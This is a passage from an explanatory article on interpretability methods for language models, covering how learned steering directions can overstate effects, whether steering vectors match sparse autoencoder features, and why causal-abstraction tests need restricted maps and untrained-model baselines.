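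Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favors such parts. In a movie-review task with a small Qwen model, a direction trained this way changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the network's own effect. They recommend comparing the effect of any learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. By this comparison, even the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a somewhat inflated effect.

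Difference-in-means vectors aren't trained this way, so they don't have this source of inflation. But adding a large multiple of one can still push activations to values they never normally take, which might activate a dormant pathway.

### Steering vectors and autoencoder features

To test whether a model represents a concept along the vector that steers it, we can check whether the vector contains the concept's sparse autoencoder feature. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, 2026) applied this test to 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, using four steering methods at five layers. The matching feature was among a vector's top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors from gradient training had the largest effects on behavior but were nearly orthogonal to the matching features. For other methods, the apparent matches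 mostly involved formatting and syntax.

The autoencoders could be at fault. *AxBench* (Wu et al.), which supplied many of the concepts, found that difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting concepts and that autoencoders were not competitive. A concept may also have no single matching feature. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) finds that concepts are spread over many features. If a vector were an equal mix of 100 orthogonal features, its cosine with each would be only 0.1, and the 20 features with the highest cosines would be close to arbitrary.

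The test may also look for the wrong kind of feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) shows that a feature can detect a concept but have little effect on the output. Choosing features by their effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold. A steering vector might therefore contain a feature that produces the concept but not the one that detects it. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also reports better steering with autoencoders than AxBench did, and questions the benchmark's labels and automatic scoring.

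Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that orthogonal changes to a steering vector hardly affected how well it worked. If many vectors steer equally well, successful steering doesn't show which of them the model uses, if any.

An intervention can also succeed when researchers have misidentified what it changes. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a subspace that seemed to represent truth because intervening on it could correct models' mistakes in checking arithmetic. On new problems, a probe on this subspace recovered the model's own prediction perfectly but the correct answer only at chance. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests testing such interventions on problems that the model already handles well, where a vector that merely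 favors one label would cause new errors.

Shukla's result is therefore good evidence against treating successful steering as proof that a model represents a concept along the vector. It doesn't show whether the vector or the autoencoder describes the concept better. A positive control would help separate the two explanations. For example, researchers could build vectors from known autoencoder features, add realistic noise, and check whether the test recovers those features. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out, even a close match doesn't show that changing the feature would change behavior.

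### Why some restriction is necessary

If researchers respond to a failed linear test by allowing any non-linear method, the test becomes too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this for causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

In this kind of test, researchers learn a reversible map from activations to new coordinates and assign some of those coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They swap the assigned coordinates between two inputs, convert the result back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. The swap succeeds if the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the map is a rotation, learning it means choosing directions in activation space.

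If the map is unrestricted, a perfect result is possible under fairly mild conditions. As long as every input produces a different activation, the map can act as a lookup table that encodes which inputs the swapped coordinates came from and returns an activation that makes the network produce the predicted output. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

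Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen on a task much like the one with Mary and John. With a flexible non-linear map, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. In a 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to that score only after full training. The flexible map failed on names that were not in its training data, so it had not found a general representation of the sentence's structure.

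Allowing only linear maps avoids the lookup table, but the test then assumes the linear representation hypothesis. A success is still informative because linear maps can fail, though a failure may mean only that the representation isn't linear. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be and recommend deciding case by case.

Whatever map researchers choose, they can apply the same method to an untrained copy of the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this control for interpretability methods in general. In one example, a probe predicted the sentiment of movie reviews from an untrained model's activations. Random weights still preserve some information about which words a review contains, so the probe's success doesn't show that training created a representation of sentiment. The trained model's result has to be clearly better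 than this baseline and hold for names, questions or topics that the researchers didn't use to fit the map.
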